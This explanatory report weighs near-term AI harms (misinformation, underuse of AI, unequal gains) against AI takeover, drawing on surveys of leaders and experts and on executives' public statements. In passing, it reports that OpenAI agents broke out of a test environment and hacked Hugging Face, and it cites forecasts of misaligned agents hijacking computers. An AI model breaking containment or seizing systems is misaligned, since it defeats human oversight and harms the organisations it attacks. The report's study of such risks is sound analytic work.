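# Do AI's near-term problems of misinformation and productivity matter more to leaders than the risk of AI takeover?

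## The risks being compared and the leaders who compare them

Company heads, officials and researchers disagree about which danger from artificial intelligence (AI) deserves attention first. Some point to problems people already face, such as false information, job losses, and missing out on AI's benefits by using it badly or too little. Others point to the chance that AI systems permanently escape human control.

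Technology executives took sharply different public positions on AI's risks in September 2026. On the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Less than two weeks later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed fears about existential threats from AI as a "distraction", as Ruberry reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (2026). Huang had said in July, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), that scaring workers and companies away from AI is the greater danger.

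### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines might take control. The modern dispute among leaders dates from 30 May 2023. That day the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

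Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind current AI. No leader of Meta signed, and neither did Yann LeCun, who then worked at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out. DW also noted that the signatories did not describe the risks, say how severe they thought the risks were, or name anyone responsible for reducing them.

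The sentence compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with other harms from AI, so a person could sign it and still think misinformation is the more pressing problem. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named misinformation among the immediate risks and asked governments and industry to confront both those risks and the risk of extinction. The ranking of one above the other came from the debate that followed. Critics made what researchers now call the distraction argument. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises it as the claim that a focus on improbable catastrophes diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that people, often in marginalised communities, already suffer.

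### The losses at issue

**Harm from false information.** Misinformation is false or misleading content that people spread by mistake. When they spread it on purpose, it is called disinformation. AI can add to both. A chatbot may give a wrong answer to someone who believes it and passes it on, and a propagandist may use one to write a thousand fake comments. The harm is what happens when people act on falsehoods or stop believing things that are true.

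The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that governments use as a common reference, classifies these two routes differently. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, the report divides risks into three categories. Malicious use includes influence and manipulation, such as deliberate disinformation campaigns. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of control, which covers an AI takeover. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market.

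**Productivity forgone or badly shared.** Productivity is output per hour worked, or per unit of all inputs when economists also count capital and energy. One way a society can lose out is through underuse, when people and firms do not take up tools that would help them. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's briefing on the report of the same name, reports that at the start of 2026 over half the population used AI in some countries, while under a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Low use does not prove underuse, since some people have good reasons to abstain and others have no electricity or internet connection, but underuse could still account for much of a gap that wide.

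A society may also adopt AI widely but share the gains badly. According to Computer Weekly, the International Monetary Fund concluded in January 2024 that AI would "likely worsen overall inequality" unless governments acted. This concern is separate from underuse, and someone who fears mass layoffs may want slower adoption, the opposite of the remedy for forgone output.

A society can fail to use AI well by using it badly, as with false information, or by using it too little, as with lost productivity. Badly shared gains also count as bad use, though wages, taxes and ownership are more to blame than the software. In all these cases, people stay in charge of the technology and can, at least in principle, correct course.

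**AI takeover** means that AI systems gain lasting control over people or institutions against human wishes. It is the extreme form of loss of control, which covers any situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Official definitions of loss of control differ. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, it is enough that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The definition in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is narrower, covering only cases where AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", a wording that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts.

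*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a scale that helps to sort the cases. It grades loss of control by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt):

| Degree | Severity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Low | Low |
| Bounded loss of control | High | Low |
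| Strict loss of control | High | High |

Takeover belongs in the bottom row. The best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI start-up Hugging Face, probably belongs in the top row because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. When leaders warn about "loss of control", it matters a good deal which row they mean.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems work around or against human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or because competitors have already done so. The passive kind makes takeover harder to distinguish from bad use, since it begins with people choosing to rely on AI too much.

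Takeover is also different from extinction. Existential risk covers human extinction and permanent, severe damage to humanity's prospects. People could cause either without losing control of any AI system, for instance by using AI to design a lethal pathogen. Humanity could also survive a takeover in a diminished position. A leader who signed the 2023 statement therefore expressed a view on extinction from AI by any route, and a survey question about extinction does not measure belief in takeover.

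### Near, certain and recoverable

People often label the two sides of this dispute "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) showed in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that writers used these words for how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how well anyone understands the problem and how large the stakes are, and sometimes switched meaning within one definition. In one of their examples, from 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on such systems arriving soon.

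For the losses compared here, it helps to keep three distinctions apart: near or distant in time, certain or speculative, recoverable or permanent.

In 2025 it was still common to give AI takeover a low priority because it seemed far off. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advised policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, partly on the ground that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. That premise no longer holds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned agents (agents pursuing aims their makers did not intend) could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.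 That would fall short of control over humanity, and the forecast may be wrong. But people who warn of takeover now place the risk a year or two away, so anyone who ranks it low needs a reason other than its being far off.

Some harms from AI already have documented victims, while takeover has none. Estimates of its probability rest on judgement. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10–20% but also calls such figures a "wild guess", as Scribner notes in *Enough predictions* (2026). Some risks labelled near-term are also uncertain. AI-made falsehoods do circulate, but how much damage they do is an open question, and mass unemployment from AI is a forecast, like takeover.

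The risks also differ in whether people can recover from them. A firm that adopts AI two years late can catch up, and a newspaper can correct a false story, but people may not get a second chance after an AI takeover. This difference doesn't match the near-term and long-term labels perfectly. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from algorithms already in use could have irreversible consequences for inequality. If so, those injustices would be near-term, fairly certain and permanent.

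*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) offers some evidence on which of these distinctions divide people. The study analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk up to March 2026. It used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, sort the premises by type (current fact, forecast, cause, definition or value) and compare optimists with pessimists to find where their premises clash. On existential risk, claims about causes made up 40% of the basic clashes, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values only 11%.

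The disagreement between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI's capabilities to grow gradually and countermeasures to keep up, whereas Yampolskiy thinks that an existential failure leaves no chance to recover.

Disagreements about forecasts made up 48% of the basic disagreements over jobs, nearly twice their share in the debate on existential risk. This counts against treating job losses as the solid, present-day concern and takeover as the speculative one. The study is a limited guide to leaders in general because podcast guests are a select group, many of them technologists, and Koçak and colleagues did not include misinformation among the debates they compared.

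### Who counts as a leader

Four groups appear in this dispute, and their members decide different things.

Heads of AI companies control the pace of development most directly, because they choose what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. In September, for example, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. His follow-up essay of 30 November, outlined in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), combines further voluntary steps with proposals for legislation. Competition limits what one company will do alone. More than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a letter saying that each firm is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself, though Huang rejects that premise, as Dina reports in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026). Huang belongs in this group because Nvidia supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic.

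These leaders all have money at stake in the answer. Nvidia gains when more people use AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

Chief executives outside the AI industry decide whether their firms adopt AI, which jobs it changes and what happens to the people who held them. Their choices largely determine how much productivity a country gains from AI, but these executives have almost no say over how developers train frontier models. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan, warned at the 2026 World Economic Forum of "civil unrest" if governments and companies fail to soften AI's effect on jobs.

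Officials and politicians write the rules, fund research and set the terms of trade, and they may act on several risks at once. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing rapid adoption of AI while treating some frontier systems as a threat to national security. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the administration had put export controls on Anthropic's latest models and that the president had signed an order for voluntary government screening of new models before release. Officials also face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

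Prominent researchers such as Hinton, Bengio and LeCun do not control budgets on that scale. They influence the other groups through what they choose to study and what they say in public. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, helped shape it.

### What leaders put first and what they should

Which risk leaders put first is a factual question. Surveys, speeches and decisions are all evidence, but they may conflict, and how a leader ranks the risks is an uncertain guide to what that leader will do. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, yet wrote in 2026 that slowing AI "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Huang calls the fear of catastrophe a distraction,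 but also says that labs unable to contain their experiments should shut down.

Counting opinions cannot settle which risk leaders should put first. A bank's chief executive may reasonably spend the week on fraud and retraining while believing that an AI takeover would be far worse, because a bank can do something about fraud and retraining. How a leader should rank the risks depends on how likely each loss is, how large it would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much that leader's attention would reduce it.

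## How leaders and experts rank the risks in surveys

Leaders and AI researchers usually rank misinformation above anything resembling AI takeover when pollsters ask which risks worry them most. But specialists in AI risk rank false information below the dangers of highly capable AI when they estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The same person can give both answers, because one question is about worry and the other is about probability. Leaders did not directly compare misinformation, lost productivity and takeover in any of the surveys below, so each survey provides only part of the ranking.

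### Polls of political and business leaders

The broadest sample of leaders is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which came out on 14 January. The Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, polled over 1,300 leaders and experts on more than 30 global risks, from armed conflict to pollution. It ranked the risks for three periods:

| Risk | In 2026 | Over two years | Over ten years |
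|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |

Respondents ranked misinformation second among risks over the next two years, behind geoeconomic confrontation, in which governments use trade, finance and technology as weapons. Respondents from every sector counted misinformation among the key risks for that period, and younger people ranked it first. Over the next ten years, three environmental risks ranked above it.

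Respondents ranked AI 30th among risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. Its ten-year rank rose only one place from the previous year's edition, so the gap does not reflect sudden alarm among leaders. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents ranked AI low on the two-year list because they see its harms as distant, or because they count those harms under other risks such as armed conflict or misinformation.

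Distance in time cannot be the whole explanation, because AI ranked eighth for 2026 itself in the same survey. The ranking method probably matters too. For 2026, the Forum counted how many respondents chose each risk as the top one, and 4% was enough for AI's eighth place (misinformation got 7%). For the later periods, it used a severity score. A risk that a small minority fears above all others can rank higher in a count of first choices than on a score that reflects everyone's opinion.

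The Forum's categories also only loosely match this question. People spread plenty of misinformation without AI, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" could mean anything from layoffs to takeover. A respondent who ranked AI low among two-year risks may have had no view on takeover.

Chief executives have answered more detailed questions about AI, mostly as a risk to their own businesses. The Conference Board, an American business research group, polled over 1,700 executives, including over 750 chief executives, for its C-Suite Outlook 2026. It found that 38% of American chief executives and 30% of those worldwide expected AI to affect their companies negatively in 2026. Worldwide, fewer expected damage from political polarisation (26%) or climate events (17%). The AI figures are corrected for an error that The Conference Board found in its analysis in February, so earlier press reports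 may differ. Still, 42% of the same executives worldwide made AI and other technology their top investment priority.

In February, the 142 chief executives in The Conference Board's quarterly confidence poll ranked AI and new technology as the top risk to their industries (*US CEO Confidence*). CIO Dive, a news site for technology executives, reported that 60% cited this risk, up seven points from the previous quarter and one point ahead of geopolitical risk.

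CIO Dive's reporter explained the ranking by saying that companies that invest too little in AI may fall behind bolder rivals, while those that invest too much may earn a poor return and anger their investors. The Conference Board gave no reasons for the ranking in its release, so the poll is not proof that chief executives fear both mistakes. The explanation does fit their plans, because the share expecting to raise capital spending rose from 22% to 35% in the same quarter. If the explanation is right, many executives worry that their own firms use AI too little.

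The group polled chief executives again between 21 September and 5 October, this time 131 heads of Fortune 500 companies. Peck (2026), in *CEO confidence drops into negative territory*, reported that their concern about AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics had risen significantly in three months, and that 94% listed cybersecurity threats among their top AI-related concerns. Those threats could include both criminals using AI to write malicious code and AI agents breaking into systems without being told to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Few of these executives seem to expect AI to shrink their own workforces. In a separate survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 89% of American chief executives said they would increase headcount over the next three years as AI created new business.

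These results don't show how likely chief executives think an AI takeover is. The Conference Board asked them about risks to their companies and industries, and a takeover would be a strange answer because it would threaten every industry at once.

### The single greatest worry of AI researchers

Researchers have faced a more open question. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses to a survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. One question read "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box for the answer. The team read the 3,718 answers they received and sorted them into 51 categories, giving a single answer up to three labels where it touched on several subjects. These are the categories that bear most closely on the present comparison:

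| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Overuse | 3.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues use the figure for existential risk to argue that the field of AI safety gives too much priority to speculative, long-term dangers. They conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology and worry mainly about how people will use it.

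The result is good evidence that existential risk was not the main worry of most AI researchers in 2024. But the gap between misinformation and loss of control is narrower than a comparison of 8.8% with 3.4% suggests, because the 3.4% covers only answers labelled existential risk, for which the team's example is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". The team put worries about handing high-stakes decisions to AI without knowing whether it shared human interests under alignment and control, and fears of humanity gradually losing agency under disempowerment. Together these three categories make up at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers may have carried more than one label. Adding manipulation (1.9%) and "slop", meaning low-quality AI content (1.1%), would bring misinformation to at most 11.8%, which is still higher.

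No worry dominated, either. Malicious use, the most common answer, made up barely a tenth of the total. A question that allows only one answer also can't show how a person regards the other worries, or whether they see both high risks and high benefits in AI. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which the O'Donovan team discuss, the largest group (40.9%) saw both.

Few researchers named missing out on AI's benefits as a worry. Only 1% of answers concerned slowing progress, while 3.3% concerned overuse. The researchers did expect AI to be useful, since 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. They may have expected the benefits to arrive anyway, or being asked about "worries" may have led them to think of damage instead of lost opportunities. Few of their top worries support Huang's view that scaring people away from AI is the greater danger.

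The researchers' main worries differed with what they expected of the technology. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with human-level ability across many kinds of task, is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. This pattern fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that podcast guests seldom clashed over values.

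### Estimates of how likely and how bad

Other surveys ask people for probabilities. The best-known example among AI researchers is the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, for which the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in major venues. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

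O'Donovan and colleagues object that the question treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They add that asking for a probability reveals little about how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are, and gives researchers no room to frame their concerns differently. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, responded to questions about its methods in a 2024 online FAQ, which the critics refer readers to.

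The objection is strong against treating the 5% as a forecast, because expertise in building AI does not make a person good at predicting its effects on the world. It is weaker if the aim is to learn what researchers believe. Probabilities can show disagreement if the full distribution of answers is available and not just the median. The 5% is also compatible with the 3.4% who named existential risk in 2024. The earlier figure is the probability that a typical respondent gave to a disaster, while the later one is the share of people who ranked that disaster first. Researchers could all believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still name something else as their top worry.

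The most detailed recent estimates come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous answers and reasons from each round. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran for three rounds from September to November 2025. Experts considered 24 risks but rated severity only for the subjects they said they knew.

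For each of these risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures.

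| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

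Saeri and colleagues state that practical measures cut the chance of AI pursuing its own goals by eight points, to 9%, which implies a chance of about 17% without them.

In the experts' ratings, false information ranks above AI pursuing its own goals by mean severity but below it by chance of catastrophe. Only 0.05 points separate the first and fifth risks on mean severity. Presumably the experts expected false information to do moderate or severe harm more reliably, while they thought a misaligned AI more likely to do either limited or enormous harm. Dangerous capabilities lead false information by almost nine percentage points on the chance of catastrophe, and the 95% confidence intervals (16.9–26.4% and 8.9–18.1%) overlap only slightly.

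Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, which produced a third ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied with the loss of a shared sense of reality at 21.6%. Problems with information had ranked below dangerous capabilities when the panel estimated harm, but the two were about level when experts chose their main concerns. Some of the change may reflect who answered, because experts could choose risks outside their own fields here.

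The study's list of 24 risks does not include underuse of AI, so the experts could not express worry about missing out on its gains. They could express worry about how society shares those gains, because the list includes inequality and unemployment, which they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with practical measures.

### One person, opposite rankings

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the question. Suppose an official believes that, over the next five years, AI-made misinformation has a 90% chance of costing the world $200 billion. She gives takeover a 1% chance and values the loss at $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's economic output. She expects negligible harm from either risk if the loss does not occur.

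Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. For misinformation that is 0.9 × $200 billion, or $180 billion. For takeover it is 0.01 × $100 trillion, or $1 trillion, more than five times as much. Yet she might sincerely name misinformation when a pollster asks what worries her most, because she expects it to happen, she sees some of it every week, and her ministry can do something about it.

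| What the pollster measures | Misinformation | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Single greatest worry | Named | Not named |
| Chance of a catastrophe (over $100 billion) | 90% | 1% |
| Mean severity on a 1–5 scale | 4.6 | 1.04 |
| Expected loss | $180 billion | $1 trillion |

A survey that asks for probabilities and severities can still have this problem. The official would also put misinformation far ahead on the Delphi study's measures, because the top level of its severity scale has no upper limit, so a $200 billion loss is rated the same as human extinction. Below the top, each level of financial loss is about a hundred times larger than the one before, but every step counts equally in the mean. The mean is therefore closer to an average order of magnitude than to an expected loss.

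Saeri and colleagues used one scale for many kinds of harm. They acknowledge that its levels may not be equivalent across those kinds, and that a global authoritarian regime nobody could remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts also could not record a belief that one catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than another. The study therefore supports the claim that experts see a substantial chance of very serious harm from both false information and advanced AI, but it cannot establish which has the greater expected loss.

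The example shows that a person's top worry is poor evidence of their beliefs about expected losses. It does not show that takeover deserves the higher rank, because the official's numbers are made up. If she thought the chance of takeover was below 0.18%, misinformation would also have the larger expected loss.

The time horizon can also reverse how a survey ranks risks. Chief executives mostly answered about the coming months or year and the Delphi panel about five years, while O'Donovan and colleagues set no period. Among the Forum's respondents, AI ranked 28 places below misinformation over two years but only one place below it over ten. A leader who thinks AI will become dangerous in eight years would seem unconcerned about it in the two-year ranking but not in the ten-year one.

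### Categories that mix misuse with loss of control

The Delphi study's leading risk, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", is much broader than takeover. It covers an AI's ability to do things such as deceive people, develop weapons, hack and spread copies of itself. As Saeri and colleagues define it, the harm may come from malicious people, misaligned AI systems or a simple failure. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen could count towards the 21.5%, even though nobody has lost control of the AI. The figure is therefore not experts' estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

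The category closest to AI takeover is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's companion website, it includes AI that seeks power or copies itself to other machines, but also AI that acts against ethical standards or its users' aims. An AI agent that caused $100 billion of damage before engineers shut it down would count as a catastrophe but not a takeover. Passive loss of control belongs mainly to another category, "loss of human agency and autonomy". Fear of takeover could appear under at least three headings.

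The Delphi study's 12.8% figure for misinformation probably understates how seriously the experts take false information as a whole, because it covers only falsehoods that AI spreads by accident. The study treats personalised content that destroys a shared view of reality as a separate risk, and groups deliberate disinformation with surveillance and censorship in a third category.

Splitting a subject into separate items affects the results most when respondents can choose only a few, because it divides the votes. O'Donovan and colleagues split existential risk from alignment, while the Forum grouped every harm from AI under one heading but gave misinformation its own. These choices are reasonable for surveys with a broad purpose, but they prevent a direct comparison of how misinformation and takeover rank across the surveys.

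### Who answered, and when

The two large expert surveys reached very different people. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had published papers on AI and related subjects. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of those invited. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and many applied AI to other fields or studied its social effects. The survey was only in English. The team accept that people who like answering questions about AI and society may differ from their colleagues, though it is hard to say which way this moved the results.

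The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk. Of the 826 people Saeri and colleagues invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) took part. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks, so the team could not calculate a response rate for them. People who study AI's dangers and volunteer for a survey about them may well be more worried than the average expert. The team also cite research showing that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a proven record do. Forecasting tournaments with a far stricter definition of catastrophe (800 million deaths instead of one million) have produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. For these reasons, the Delphi study's ranking of risks is more useful than its absolute percentages.

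These surveys are weak evidence of what the people who direct AI's development think. Only nine members of the Delphi panel worked at a frontier AI company, and only 12 worked in government. Academic researchers gave most of the answers in the O'Donovan survey, and the chief executives in the Conference Board's polls mainly run companies that buy AI. The public statements and decisions of the heads of the leading AI developers are better evidence of their views than any of these surveys.

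Most of the answers are also old for this subject. The O'Donovan paper appeared in March 2026, but the researchers it surveyed responded in mid-2024. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, and the Forum and the Conference Board published their results in January 2026. All of them predate the acceleration in AI progress that Amodei dates to about the summer of 2026, and the public argument over slowing development that followed in September. An expert who thought in 2024 that takeover was too distant to worry about could have had good reasons then and have changed their mind since.

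Of the surveys here, only the Conference Board's autumn poll took place after those events. The chief executives it polled were more worried about AI than three months earlier, but Peck does not report any question about losing control of it. Cybersecurity was the concern nearly all of them shared.

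## The case for putting near-term problems first

Two groups argue that leaders should deal with AI's near-term problems before they worry about a takeover. The first, which includes some of the largest technology companies, fears that people will use AI too little. The second, which includes campaigners and some academics, fears the harm that AI already does or soon will do to workers, pupils and voters. The groups give much the same reasons for not putting takeover first, but they want different policies.

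### Using AI too little

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), written for a European project on AI ethics, describes underuse of AI as a problem alongside the risks of overuse and misuse. Underuse creates opportunity costs, the benefits a society gives up. It happens when "fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns or excessive reaction" keep a society from using AI to its full potential, for example through heavy-handed regulation, too little investment or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

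Low use counts as underuse only if people hold back for "the wrong reasons". A hospital underuses AI if it turns down a good diagnostic program because of a rumour, but not if it turns one down for performing badly on the hospital's own patients. Anyone who blames underuse on fear of an AI takeover must therefore show that the fear is exaggerated. Floridi and colleagues did not dismiss the fear themselves, and warned that people might hand important decisions to AI systems and then lose the ability to monitor those systems or correct their mistakes.

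The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, a member of that project, later applied the idea to medicine. *The underuse of AI in the health sector* (Pagallo, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) defines the opportunity cost as the productivity and quality that a health system would gain from using AI, minus the cost of buying and maintaining the technology. For example, if AI would bring a hospital gains worth €5 million a year and cost €2 million a year to buy and maintain, the hospital loses €3 million a year by doing without it. The hospital loses nothing if the AI would cost more than the gains are worth.

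Real numbers for this sum are hard to find. Pagallo and colleagues admit that research on what AI underuse costs health systems is "in its infancy", and suggest this may be partly because the losses are invisible. The figures they quote come from ordinary medical care, such as an American estimate that every dollar paid for an outpatient visit comes with another 15 cents in opportunity costs. The European Parliament called underuse of AI a "major threat" in 2020, but that was a political judgement about a threat nobody had measured.

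The known reasons hospitals hold back from AI are mostly practical and far removed from fear of an AI takeover. Some hospitals lack the money for hardware, maintenance and trained staff, and complicated purchasing rules may put French public hospitals off expensive systems. In a 2019 survey of French university hospitals, 24% said AI was not really a priority for them, although 81% thought it a very important subject for hospitals in general. Doctors worry about their legal position if a patient comes to harm, about programs whose reasoning they cannot follow, and about machines replacing them.

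The United Nations calls this problem "missed uses". In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened an advisory body of 39 experts from 33 countries. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), describes missed uses as a failure to take advantage of AI's benefits and share them "because of lack of trust or missing enablers such as capacity gaps". Google's *Unlocking AI's potential* quotes a different sentence from the same body, which attributes missed uses to "an excess of caution".

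The choice of sentence matters because each suggests a different remedy. If people are too cautious, leaders can encourage them. Google uses the quotation to introduce an "AI opportunity agenda" of investment in infrastructure, workforce planning and widespread adoption. If people lack skills, equipment or grounds for trust, encouragement will do little. The UN body treated missed uses as a reason for more governance, warning that without it AI's benefits may never arrive, or may reach only a few countries and companies. Google also wants governance that earns trust, but it emphasizes adoption.

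Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on AI if it failed to improve health, education, public services and the competitiveness of firms of every size. He added that "diffusion is everything", meaning the spread of AI through the whole economy. According to the transcript and summary in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he also said that the AI boom is probably a bubble if people talk only about technology firms.

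Nadella returned to the subject in June, when he told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI companies cannot tell the public that all white-collar jobs are going and that AI might even be a weapon, and then ask for all the electricity to build data centres. Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry must "walk the walk", because a story about AI's benefits will not persuade people by itself.

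His argument explains why an AI company should care about ordinary usefulness. It is weaker as an argument about what society should fear most, because the public would not lose much by withdrawing its permission from AI that did little good. The loss would be serious only if people gave up on AI just before it became useful, or if they judged all AI by its worst products.

Nadella also treats loss of control as a real possibility. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reported his 13 September post on X responding to Amodei's call for slower development. He wrote that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and stays under human control. He welcomed both "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right and the proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies.

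Huang goes much further, saying in a CBS interview broadcast on 20 September that there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he called concerns about AI safety legitimate but saw them mainly as an engineering problem, which companies should solve by assigning engineers to safety and verification. Earlier that month, at a G20 event, he argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone. He compared AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced (Hong, 2026, *Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*).

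The 0% forecast applies only to the end of the world, and only until 2030. People could lose control of AI systems without the world ending, or after 2030. Even within those limits, it is a bolder forecast than any Huang criticises. Scribner reports that when the podcast host Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of societal collapse, he replied that it was "not grounded on science". He may be right, and Hinton largely agrees, but if nobody can calculate the probability, there is no calculation behind the 0% either.

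Huang also believes that frightening people is itself harmful. He told Klein that young people might not go to college because they expect AI to destroy their job prospects. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*, reports a similar warning from May that apocalyptic talk from chief executives can lead to shortages of workers in critical jobs. Both examples are about predictions of mass job losses, so they are reasons not to exaggerate one near-term problem, but they offer little evidence about whether talk of takeover makes anyone use AI less.

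### Harm from AI already in use

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies how people work with AI, said in an interview that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse" but that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from problems already on their way (Mills 2026, *Wharton's Mollick*, 2 November). He thinks that if public alarm focuses on the idea that AI will kill everyone, people won't be able to talk about anything else.

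Mollick worries about both bad uses of AI and missed benefits, and jobs are his main example. He wants policies that encourage firms to use AI for augmentation, where it helps people do their jobs better, and discourage automation, where it does the jobs without them. He also says that AI is damaging schools even though it could become a tutor for every child, and that it could improve health care in many ways besides the cancer cures that companies promise.

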